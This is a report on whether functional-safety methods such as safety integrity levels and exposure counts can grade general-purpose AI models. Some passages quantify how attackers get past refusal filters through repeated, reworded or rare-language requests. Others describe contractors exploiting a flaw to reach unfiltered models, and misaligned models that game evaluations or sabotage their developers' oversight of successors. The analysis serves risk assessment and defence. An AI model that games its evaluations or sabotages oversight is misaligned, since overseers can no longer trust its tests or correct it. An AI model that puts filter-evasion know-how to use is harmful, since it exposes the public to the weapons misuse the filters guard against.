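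The result applies to an argument in which every part must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. If two arguments each deserve 80% confidence and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Two separate shutdown channels reduce risk in the same way, and in both cases the benefit shrinks if the failures share a cause. For example, two arguments that rely on the same capability test could fail together.

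Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities for the individual parts with a version of the Delphi method, in which language models replace the panel of experts who would normally make the estimates. Outsiders could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which they can't easily do with a developer's private judgement. The estimates can still be wrong, particularly if the models share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues see much of the benefit in the search for doubts, which improves a safety case even if nobody believes the final percentage. They also want people from outside the company to take part.

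They also describe how a developer can justify a probability indirectly, by complying with a standard. ISO 26262, for example, specifies how much rigour a carmaker must apply to a given risk. Redmill would object that compliance doesn't prove the failure rate, but at least the carmaker doesn't have to decide for itself when it has done enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer makes that decision alone.

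## Can a general-purpose model be given a safety integrity level?

The simplest way to find out whether an existing safety standard would suit a general-purpose model is to try one.

### One model, three jobs

Suppose people use the same chatbot to write a birthday poem, suggest a drug dose and run a company's servers, where it can restart machines and change settings. ISO 26262 applies only to cars, but its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability are general enough to apply to these three uses. The scores below are rough judgements, and another analyst might score the uses differently.

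| Use | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | S0: no injury | – | – | None |
| Dose for a hospital doctor, checked by a pharmacist | S3: an overdose can kill | E4: risky drugs are common | C1: the pharmacist should catch an error | ASIL B |
| Dose for a patient alone at home | S3: an overdose can kill | E4: the patient takes a risky drug daily | C3: nobody checks | ASIL D |
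| Servers of an online shoe shop | S0: the shop only loses sales | – | – | None |
| Servers that route emergency calls | S3: a missed call can be fatal | E4: calls arrive all day | C2: staff can switch to a backup line | ASIL C |

The model is the same in every row, but the results range from no level to the strictest one. Two of the three jobs, "suggest a dose" and "run the servers", were too vague to score, so each was split into two rows. The two dose rows differ only in whether a pharmacist checks the answer.

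Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as a black box and judge whether it needs a SIL by what happens if its output is wrong. In their view, an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it, but a nursing robot that gives out medicine surely needs one. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on what the system does with the words and whether there is a safe backup.

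One could give the model the highest level that any of its uses requires. IEC does this with a controller that runs two functions without enough separation, and a chatbot likewise uses the same weights to write poems and recommend drug doses. But if one use required ASIL D, the developer would have to meet that standard even for writing poems. The level would also be provisional, because a customer could later connect the model to something more dangerous.

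The model therefore has no level of its own. Engineers could still assign a level to each application, to the model for a set of assumed uses, or to a safeguard around the model.

### Grading each application

A hospital that builds a dosing assistant can analyse the hazards, set a safety integrity level and show that the whole assistant meets it, including the model inside. The car industry already works this way. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes how ISO/PAS 8800 extends the ISO 26262 process to AI. Engineers start from a function of the vehicle and pass safety requirements down to the AI system that helps perform it, so they don't have to grade the AI for every possible use.

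Meeting the level is harder. In 2020, the best image classifiers still misclassified more than one image in a hundred. Lohn calculated that a system processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail only once in a thousand hours, a failure rate still at the undemanding end of the aviation scale. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, put typical classifier error rates between one in ten and one in a thousand, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say a similar shortfall is why railways do not currently use AI for such functions.

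Many of these figures come from older and narrower systems, and newer models may make far fewer mistakes. A developer would still have to demonstrate the low rate. Braband and Schäbe estimate that doing so from experience in use would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 (about 340 years for a single device) and 300 million for SIL 4 (about 34,000 years).

A chatbot that talks to 100,000 people at once would accumulate 3 million hours of operation in just over a day. But Braband and Schäbe require every copy to work in a similar environment, and writing a poem for one user is hardly similar to advising another on a prescription. The model would also have to stay the same throughout. Someone would have to notice every failure too, but a patient who receives a slightly wrong dose may never find out.

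Designers can often avoid relying on the model for safety. If an infusion pump has a fixed maximum rate, it can't deliver a tenfold overdose, whatever the model outputs. The limit is then the safety function, and engineers know how to build such a limit to a required integrity level. This works where someone can define safe limits in advance, such as a maximum dose per kilogram or a list of permitted server commands. Nobody can write a similar limit for medical advice in general, and a maximum rate doesn't protect a patient who gets too little of a drug.

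Grading applications also leaves out people who use a chatbot directly. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish this direct use from products that a company builds on a general-purpose model for a specific purpose. The maker of a hospital's dosing assistant can analyse its hazards, but when a patient at home types a question into a chatbot, no engineer has considered that particular use.

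### A part designed for unknown cars

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 lets them treat it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about how carmakers will use the part, derives safety requirements from them and tells carmakers what it assumed. Each carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold for its own design. An AI developer could similarly assume that a pharmacist will check every dose its model suggests, and work to ASIL B on that basis.

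McDermid and colleagues at the University of York consider it difficult to give even a general-purpose electric motor a safety integrity level. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles. A car might have a single motor on the rear axle, one on each rear wheel, one on every wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. The same fault can have different effects in these layouts. If the only motor stops, the car loses power, but if one of several stops, the car may pull to one side. The researchers found it more complex to cover all these layouts than to analyse an actual design.

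Unlike the motor, which had four layouts and one job, a general-purpose model has no fixed list of layouts and jobs, and its developer can't easily enforce assumptions about how it will be used. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera's supplier has to assume that body heat will show through the workers' clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. A factory manager can enforce that restriction, but if a chatbot's developer writes that a pharmacist must check every dose, the patient at home may never read it.

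Development out of context therefore seems better suited to a narrow product based on a model, such as a dosing assistant for twenty drugs that only hospitals can buy. Even then, the product would not have a SIL of its own. The new edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" an element achieves, which is a grade for how well its developers have guarded against systematic failures. A model could at most achieve a systematic capability.

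### Grading a filter

A filter that blocks harmful requests is much closer to a safety function than the model is. The filter has a defined job, and each time a harmful request arrives, it either works or fails.

Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.05, which is in the SIL 1 band, and it reduces the number of harmful requests that reach the model by a factor of 20. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try again after a refusal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 attempts and 99.4% for 100.

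| Filter's failure probability | Band | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | SIL 1 | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.005 | SIL 2 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

If a filter is ten times as reliable, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps, but an attacker with a computer can easily make a thousand attempts.

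IEC rules would also rule out the SIL 1 label. The on-demand bands are for functions needed no more than once a year, and a popular chatbot may receive a harmful request every minute. At that rate, a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests would fail three times an hour. For functions used more than once a year, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The filter could stay within that limit only if it received no more than one harmful request about every seven months.

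The 99.4% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, so it does not predict how a real filter would perform. Sending the same words 100 times may produce 100 refusals, while an attacker who rewords the request after each refusal can learn what the filter misses. The developer can limit attempts by closing an account after three, which cuts the chance of success to 14%, at least until the attacker opens another account. A single failure probability leaves out how many attempts an attacker can make and how much they can learn from each refusal.

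A probability of failure on demand makes sense when the demands are accidental. Tired doctors will keep misplacing decimal points in prescriptions, but they won't search for the mistakes that a hospital's filter misses. IEC's only requirement about people who do search for gaps is that engineers consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards and risks.

McDermid and colleagues cite published tests in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. They compare this with safety engineers' typical target of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, though they add that an acceptable rate depends on the context of use. Classifiers have since become much harder to get past, but there is no formula for converting the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newer system into a SIL.

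### Two filters with the same blind spot

A developer might add a second filter that also stops 95% of harmful requests. If the two filters fail independently, both miss a request 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, which moves the pair into the SIL 2 band. But suppose one harmful request in a hundred is in a rare language that neither filter understands. Each filter still stops 95% overall, but the two now fail together on about 1.2% of requests, which puts the pair back in the SIL 1 band. Over 100 attempts, an attacker's chance of getting at least one request through rises from 22% to 69%. An attacker who discovers the rare language can use it for every request and get past both filters each time.

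In safety engineering, a common mode failure occurs when several systems fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues expect models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, even if different companies built them. If a developer adapts one model to serve as both chatbot and filter, the two may share the same weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about "deference", a proposed argument in which a developer accepts a model as safe based on an AI adviser's assessment. They consider it the argument most prone to common mode failure, particularly if a model has learned to game its evaluation, although others present it as suitable for the most powerful models.

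Different training data would help, as would a safeguard that isn't a model, such as a limit on how many requests an account can send. So would counting what each layer stops. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case that would keep incidents below a set number. McDermid and colleagues point out that when the harm is severe enough, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, so that several layers must fail before anyone is hurt. A developer could then measure, without waiting for a catastrophe, how often people test the outer layer. The count would miss any request that no layer recognises.

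### AI in the functional safety standards

IEC 61508 has long advised against AI at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti's *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) attributes this to concerns that AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. The paper describes this advice as practically a ban in many critical industries and reports similar restrictions in standards for trains, machinery and nuclear plants. At SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, IEC 61508 neither recommends AI nor advises against it.

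The entry, whose full title is "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", may not have been about today's AI. Braband and Schäbe interpret it as covering AI that corrects or reconfigures a control system after a fault. They argue that AI that does the controlling itself is a different case. They would allow it and set aside part of the permitted failure rate for its mistakes. If a function may fail on 5 demands in 1,000, for example, the AI might be allowed 3 of those failures and the hardware 2.

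The proposal would treat software errors as random, although the standard treats them as systematic. Braband and Schäbe defend the proposal with a simple program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measurement. They can calculate how often the program will be wrong because they assume the distribution of the measurements is known. Nobody knows the distribution of everything people will ask a chatbot, and attackers deliberately change it. The proposal therefore seems plausible for a sensor that inspects identical bottles, but not for a general-purpose model.

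ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance in 2024 as the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sets out an example scheme with two scales. One scale, usage levels, describes what the AI does for a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
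| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | Decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | Looks for faults in the shutdown system |
| B1 | Helps only with development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes code that will close the valve |
| B2 | Helps only with development, where no automatic decision is possible | Drafts code for a fault display |
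| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Runs the plant in a way that makes the pressure rise more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated them | Plans the canteen menu on another computer |

One general-purpose model could do all six jobs, so the usage level belongs to the job, just as a SIL belongs to a function.

The other scale describes the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods where those standards fall short. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when ISO and IEC published the report, except at usage level D, where the AI can't affect the safety function. Deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them may be Class I.

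A frontier model would probably be in Class III for most safety functions, because nobody can specify its behaviour in advance or test more than a tiny part of it. The same model can move to Class II if researchers find good enough methods. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the technical report, writes that how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications is still an open question. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, finds a gap between AI development and conventional good practice, which developers have to fill with other safety arguments.

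ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report, will contain requirements as well as guidance. ISO/IEC registered the project for its first part in May 2024. According to the German standards body DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are meant to use this part together with the safety standards for their own field. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

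The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to the same classes. IEC registered the edition's software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. A draft of the general requirements, published by the British standards body BSI, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software that also meets TS 22440. The SIL concept can apply to hardware running software of any class, so a processor could contribute to a SIL 2 function even though the Class III model running on it could not. The final boundary may differ, because BSI's draft of the software part lists all three classes.

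iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to railway guidance that would acknowledge the potential of AI for work that isn't safety-critical and clarify how the rules apply to support tools. The amendment would make it easier to use a general-purpose model for tasks related to a safety function, but not to perform the function itself.

### Upstream and downstream safety

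McDermid and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing "downstream" from "upstream" safety. Downstream engineers assess a product where people use it. The same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a way to disable the robot before they approach.

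Upstream researchers study a model before anyone knows exactly where people will use it. They test what it can do, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and change the model in response. They also consider harms beyond physical injury, such as political manipulation, and have to keep up with models that change much faster than most machines. McDermid and colleagues see this repeated testing and revision as a different kind of reasoning from that of downstream engineers, who trace how faults combine to cause an accident.

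The attempted scoring seems to have failed because ratings for severity, exposure and controllability all depend on the setting in which a system is used, and an upstream test doesn't have one. McDermid and colleagues note that a model able to act autonomously might produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer. In their terms, the dangerous abilities that developers test for are closer to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", and are neither hazards nor failure modes. One such risk is an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers have to consider such an event across the whole aircraft, because an analysis of any one system would miss most of the damage.

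The two fields could still share information about how models fail. Downstream engineers often search for hazards with prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". For the dosing assistant, these might suggest a missing warning, an overdose and the wrong drug. McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream researchers describe general types of failure, which they call deviation classes, for engineers to apply to particular products. One type is a difference between training conditions and conditions in use. An engineer working on a self-driving car could then ask whether a model trained on French roads would misread German signs, or misjudge their distance because the signs are a different size.

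The York researchers call the idea speculative. The main difficulty they identify is that deviations are harder to define when a system lacks a narrow purpose. An overdose deviates from the correct dose, but a poem has no correct version, and much of what people ask a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. Analysts also do most of this work by hand, which would be far too slow for general-purpose models, so McDermid and colleagues want tools that inject simulated failures into models or use AI to look for new failures.

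Safety cases offer another way to connect the fields. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the argument about a general-purpose model inside a larger argument about the system that uses it. A developer could supply evidence from testing the model's capabilities and attacking its safeguards, and the hospital could add evidence about its pharmacists, pumps and patients. That way the hospital could use the developer's tests without repeating them, and the developer wouldn't have to guess how every hospital works. McDermid and colleagues also support a proposal to have a separate team present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, so that a regulator hears the strongest objections.

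Some dangers would remain even if every application had a sound safety case. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. A railway, an airline and a ferry company might each have a backup plan that relies on the other two. If all three used the same model, one fault could make all three plans fail, and each industry's regulator would have examined only its own part. McDermid and colleagues therefore propose that national AI regulators look for risks that cross industries, while existing regulators continue to assess trains, planes and ships.

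## What do capability tiers miss by leaving out how widely a model is used?

A capability tier describes what a model can do, so it stays the same when the number of users grows from ten to a billion. But if a model causes serious harm in one conversation in ten million, perhaps by wrongly telling someone that two medicines are safe to take together, the number of accidents will grow as more people use it.

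| Conversations a day | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | One in about three years |
| 1 million | One every ten days |
| 1 billion | 100 a day |

The model and its tier are the same in all three rows. At 10,000 conversations a day, the operator might go years without an accident and conclude that the model is safe. At a billion a day, an accident would happen about every 15 minutes. To reduce that to one a month, the developer would have to make the error 3,000 times rarer, a bigger improvement than the thousandfold step from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

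Tests before release would probably miss an error this rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in ten million conversations, testers need about 30 million realistic conversations without a failure. A developer may therefore release the model in good faith and learn about the error from users.

The exposure classes that carmakers use would not show the difference either, because they don't grow with sales. The company with the pressure vessel did take numbers into account when it decided to tolerate one burst a year among 200,000 vessels. But if it built two million to the same level, it would have to expect ten bursts a year.

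Anthropic deliberately leaves everyday harms out of its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses them through its usage rules and its research on social effects. That division is sensible for a single bad answer. But if each of the 100 daily harms were a death, no single conversation would be catastrophic, yet the total would be 36,500 deaths a year, more than the thousands that counted as a catastrophe in Anthropic's first policy.

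### Suicidal planning among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). Platformer reports that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania.

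In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% estimate, but applied it to a larger audience. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had put that audience at more than 900 million people a week, and OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion.

| Date | Weekly users | People with signs of suicidal planning, at 0.15% |
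|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

The last row assumes that the share hasn't changed since 2025. The number of users is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's method can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. If a third of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 0.15% of the rest would still be 1.2 million people.

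These figures show how often ChatGPT has to respond well to someone in danger. They don't show that it harmed anyone, since many of these people would have been suicidal without it, and some may have found it helpful. If it responded badly to one such person in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 1,800 people a week. A service with 10,000 weekly users would have about 15 people in this situation each week, and at the same rate would go more than a year between bad responses.

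Wide use also strains safeguards. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If each reviewer could look into 100 people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need 3,600 reviewers to cover 1.8 million people in a week. Automatic safeguards avoid this problem but can also fail. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and a year later *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that alerts about suicidal teenagers had not reached their parents.

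A model can also get worse at this while its abilities improve. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found some regressions in how they responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Better or worse results would not have moved the models across any of Anthropic's capability thresholds.

### Four parts of exposure

A model's exposure depends on how many people use it, who they are, what the model is connected to, and how much other people rely on it.

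Who uses a model affects both how often something goes wrong and how much harm it does. A careless remark about dieting may not affect most adults but may seriously harm a teenager with an eating disorder. Michigan Public cites a survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and a study that found up to one in five teenagers and young adults doing so. The mix of users can also change when the model doesn't. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups and deeper use in more countries. A safeguard that gives out a crisis line's phone number may work well in one country but be useless in another.

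The effects of a model's mistakes depend on which systems the model is connected to. If a model can only write text, a person has to act on its advice before it has any effect. The same model can shut down a company's servers by itself if it has permission to restart them. Customers often set these permissions long after the developer has finished testing.

Reliance on a model is different from its popularity. A model whose only customer runs an electricity grid could matter far more than a chatbot that a million people use to think of pet names, because nobody would suffer if the chatbot went down. Reliance also makes errors harder to catch, because people who depend on a system tend to stop checking it. And it links failures that would otherwise be separate, as with the railway, airline and ferry company whose backup plans all used one model.

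A single count of users can't replace all four. An operator could cut the number of users from a million to fifty and still increase the risk if the fifty were engineers who gave the model control of a power station.

### How developers already limit exposure

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, such as parts of cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and they apply through one programme for security teams or another for life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to monitor them. On one test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6% because of its safeguards.

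This arrangement developed during 2026. Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, as Nolan recalled in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the danger with a recent test in which Mythos took only 31 minutes to write a program that exploited an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

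Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules have allowed for differences in who can use a model. For a model that anyone can use, the ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand intensive attacks by testers. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, it required access controls and monitoring instead. Exposure therefore affected which safeguards a dangerous model needed, but not whether the model counted as dangerous.

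Restricted access may still involve a lot of people. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to The Next Web, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without checks that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. It later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones with no obvious innocent explanation. They found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring about those months but doesn't show that the vetting worked.

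The Next Web reports that a few contractors also went beyond their permitted access by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to other models. These included an early version of Mythos, which they could reach for about two weeks without its biological filters. A developer that justifies looser safeguards by a model's small number of users needs to know that this number is accurate.

The strictest restriction is to keep a model inside the company. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had no current plans to release an internal model called Model 2. Keeping a model internal removes outside users but not the other parts of exposure. A developer's own staff are likely to give a model more access than any customer could. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems.

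### The usage threshold in Anthropic's table

Anthropic's current policy takes some account of how widely a model is used. The first column of its table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold". Most of the references to usage are in one of the table's four rows, which covers misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend).

A system crosses that threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It needs only a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and concealing what it does, but it must also be "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets". These last two conditions depend more on how people use the model than on the model itself. Two copies of one model could fall on different sides of the threshold if one drafted emails and the other helped train its successor.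 A weaker model with wide permissions could also cross the threshold before a stronger one that nobody had connected to other systems.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first within major AI companies, where a model might manipulate how they train its successors or the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. It may later apply to governments. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its Mythos Preview risk report, which describes the threat as a model using its powerful access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems.

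The row on automated research depends on use, though less directly, because even a very capable model can't double the pace of AI progress if nobody uses it for research. Anthropic must also include an internal model in its Risk Reports if it uses the model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

The two rows on chemical and biological weapons are only about capability. Even the argument that Anthropic recommends for known weapons seems to concern the risk from each individual or small team separately. If the number of users doubled, this argument would be just as strong, although about twice as many people might try.

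No row sets a number of users, and Anthropic doesn't define "highly relied on" or "extensive access" with figures. It could use figures it already knows, such as the share of code that nobody reviews or the number of systems a model can change without approval. For now, outsiders have to accept Anthropic's judgement about whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

### How EU law counts users

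The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes numerical measures of how widely a model is used. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Models qualify mainly through their capabilities, which the law presumes are high enough if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But the European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII.

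Most of the criteria in Annex XIII are technical, such as the size of the model, the amount of training data and performance on tests, but two concern reach. The Commission must consider the number of registered end users, though the annex sets no threshold for it. It must also presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting businesses reflects some indirect reliance on a model as well as its popularity, because a bank that uses the model may have a million customers who have never registered for it.

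The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a threshold based only on use. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including serious effects on users' mental health.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission applied these rules to an AI chatbot for the first time (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), about three and a half times the threshold. After the decision, 28 services were under the strictest rules (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

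The number of users had not been enough to settle whether the rules applied to ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already disclosed 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature by October 2025. But the rules cover only certain kinds of service, and lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot that composes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission eventually decided that it is, partly because ChatGPT can answer questions, according to Search Engine Journal.

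The threshold applies to a service, not to the model behind it. If forty companies each built a chatbot on the same model and each had two million EU users, the model would reach up to 80 million people, but none of the services would meet the threshold. The AI Act's criteria handle this better because they apply to the model. Neither law sets a numerical threshold for what a model is connected to, although the AI Act lets the Commission consider the tools a model can use.

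### Why capability may still be the safer trigger

For the worst harms, there is good reason to set safeguards before knowing how many people will use a model, because one successful misuse may be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose one user in a million wants to make a biological weapon and would succeed with help from a model without safeguards.

| Users | Chance that at least one of them is such a person |
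|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% |

Beyond about ten million users, more growth hardly changes the answer. A popular chatbot passes that number quickly, so a developer planning a general release might as well assume maximum exposure from the start. Leaving exposure out of the tier then makes little difference. With the medicine error, however, every additional million users adds the same number of victims.

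The table supports restricted release, since releasing a model to a thousand users is much safer than releasing it to a million. But it assumes that attackers are spread evenly among users. Vetting should make them rarer, while an attacker who knows that a small group has an unguarded model has a strong reason to try to join it. The chance that the 50,000 contractors include at least one attacker is about 5% if one person in a million is an attacker, and about 40% if one in 100,000 is. Nobody knows the true rate, which is a reason not to rely on small numbers of users.

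A developer may also lose control of exposure. A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without its filters, give it to anyone and connect it to anything. If the developer had chosen weak safeguards because only 200 trusted scientists used the model, the theft would remove the reason for that choice without changing the model's abilities. This is why Anthropic's recommendations on weapons cover the theft of weights as well as ordinary use. Publishing the weights has the same effect as theft. Anyone can download them and train away the model's refusals, and the developer can neither count the users nor withdraw the model.

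Use can also grow faster than safeguards. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026. In the EU, about ten months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of 120.4 million users and the Commission's decision, and OpenAI then had four months to comply. A rule that applies only once a service is large will usually leave some period in which the service is large and unprotected. Before release, developers can test a model's capabilities, but they can only guess how many people will use it and for what.

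These arguments are strongest for biological weapons and weaker for cybercrime, where much of the damage comes from many separate attacks. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which date from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models and not the more capable Mythos class. The restrictions on Mythos may have worked, or criminals may have used whatever was easiest to get. Either way, access seems to have mattered at least as much as ability. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is that AI helps attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, not that it finds new flaws.

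The argument from capability hardly applies to harms that nobody intends. A chatbot can answer a suicidal person badly without having any dangerous ability, so a developer could lower every capability threshold and still miss the problem. It could estimate how often the problem arises by counting users and sampling their conversations, as OpenAI did.

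## What happens at the top of each scale?

IEC 61508 has no SIL 5 because it does not allow claims of less than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours, for a single electronic system. AI developers have left the top of their scale open. Anthropic named levels above ASL-3 but never finished writing them.

### Designing past SIL 4

Suppose the pressure in the vessel from the earlier example rises dangerously once a year instead of once in ten years, and the vessel has no relief valve. Without a shutdown function, it would burst every year. The company still tolerates only 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, so the shutdown function may fail on no more than 5 demands in a million. That is half the lowest failure probability IEC lets anyone claim for one system, however good its sensors are.

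As soon as engineers' calculations give SIL 4, IEC expects them to consider whether they can add protection that doesn't depend on electronics, make the accident less severe, or make the dangerous situation rarer. If they still want a SIL 4 function, they need a further numerical assessment of anything that could disable both it and the plant's other protections. In IEC 61511, its standard for process plants, IEC also asks them to consider removing the hazard at its source, and it discourages SIL 4 functions wherever there is a practicable alternative.

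| Change to the plant | Bursts a year without the shutdown | Permitted failures per demand | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Beyond SIL 4 |
| Add a relief valve that fails one time in 100 | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Also add a metal disc that bursts at a set pressure and fails one time in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| Use a pump too weak to burst the vessel | 0 | – | None needed |

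The two middle rows are valid only if the valve, the disc and the shutdown fail independently. The last row does not depend on this assumption, because no device has to work when the pressure rises.

Extra layers of software help less than extra layers of hardware. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe how Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written from the same requirements. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. In a later analysis of the data, a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as one version. If each version failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, the vote would be more than 300 times as reliable.

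Designers can't always remove the hazard either. An airliner's flight controls have to keep working until it lands. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. The paper also cites a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains, which is a thousand times stricter than the IEC floor.

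### Why nobody can demonstrate more

The IEC regards its lowest target failure rates as roughly the lowest that engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, though it accepts that a simple system might do better. Even if engineers did achieve a lower rate, they would struggle to demonstrate it statistically.

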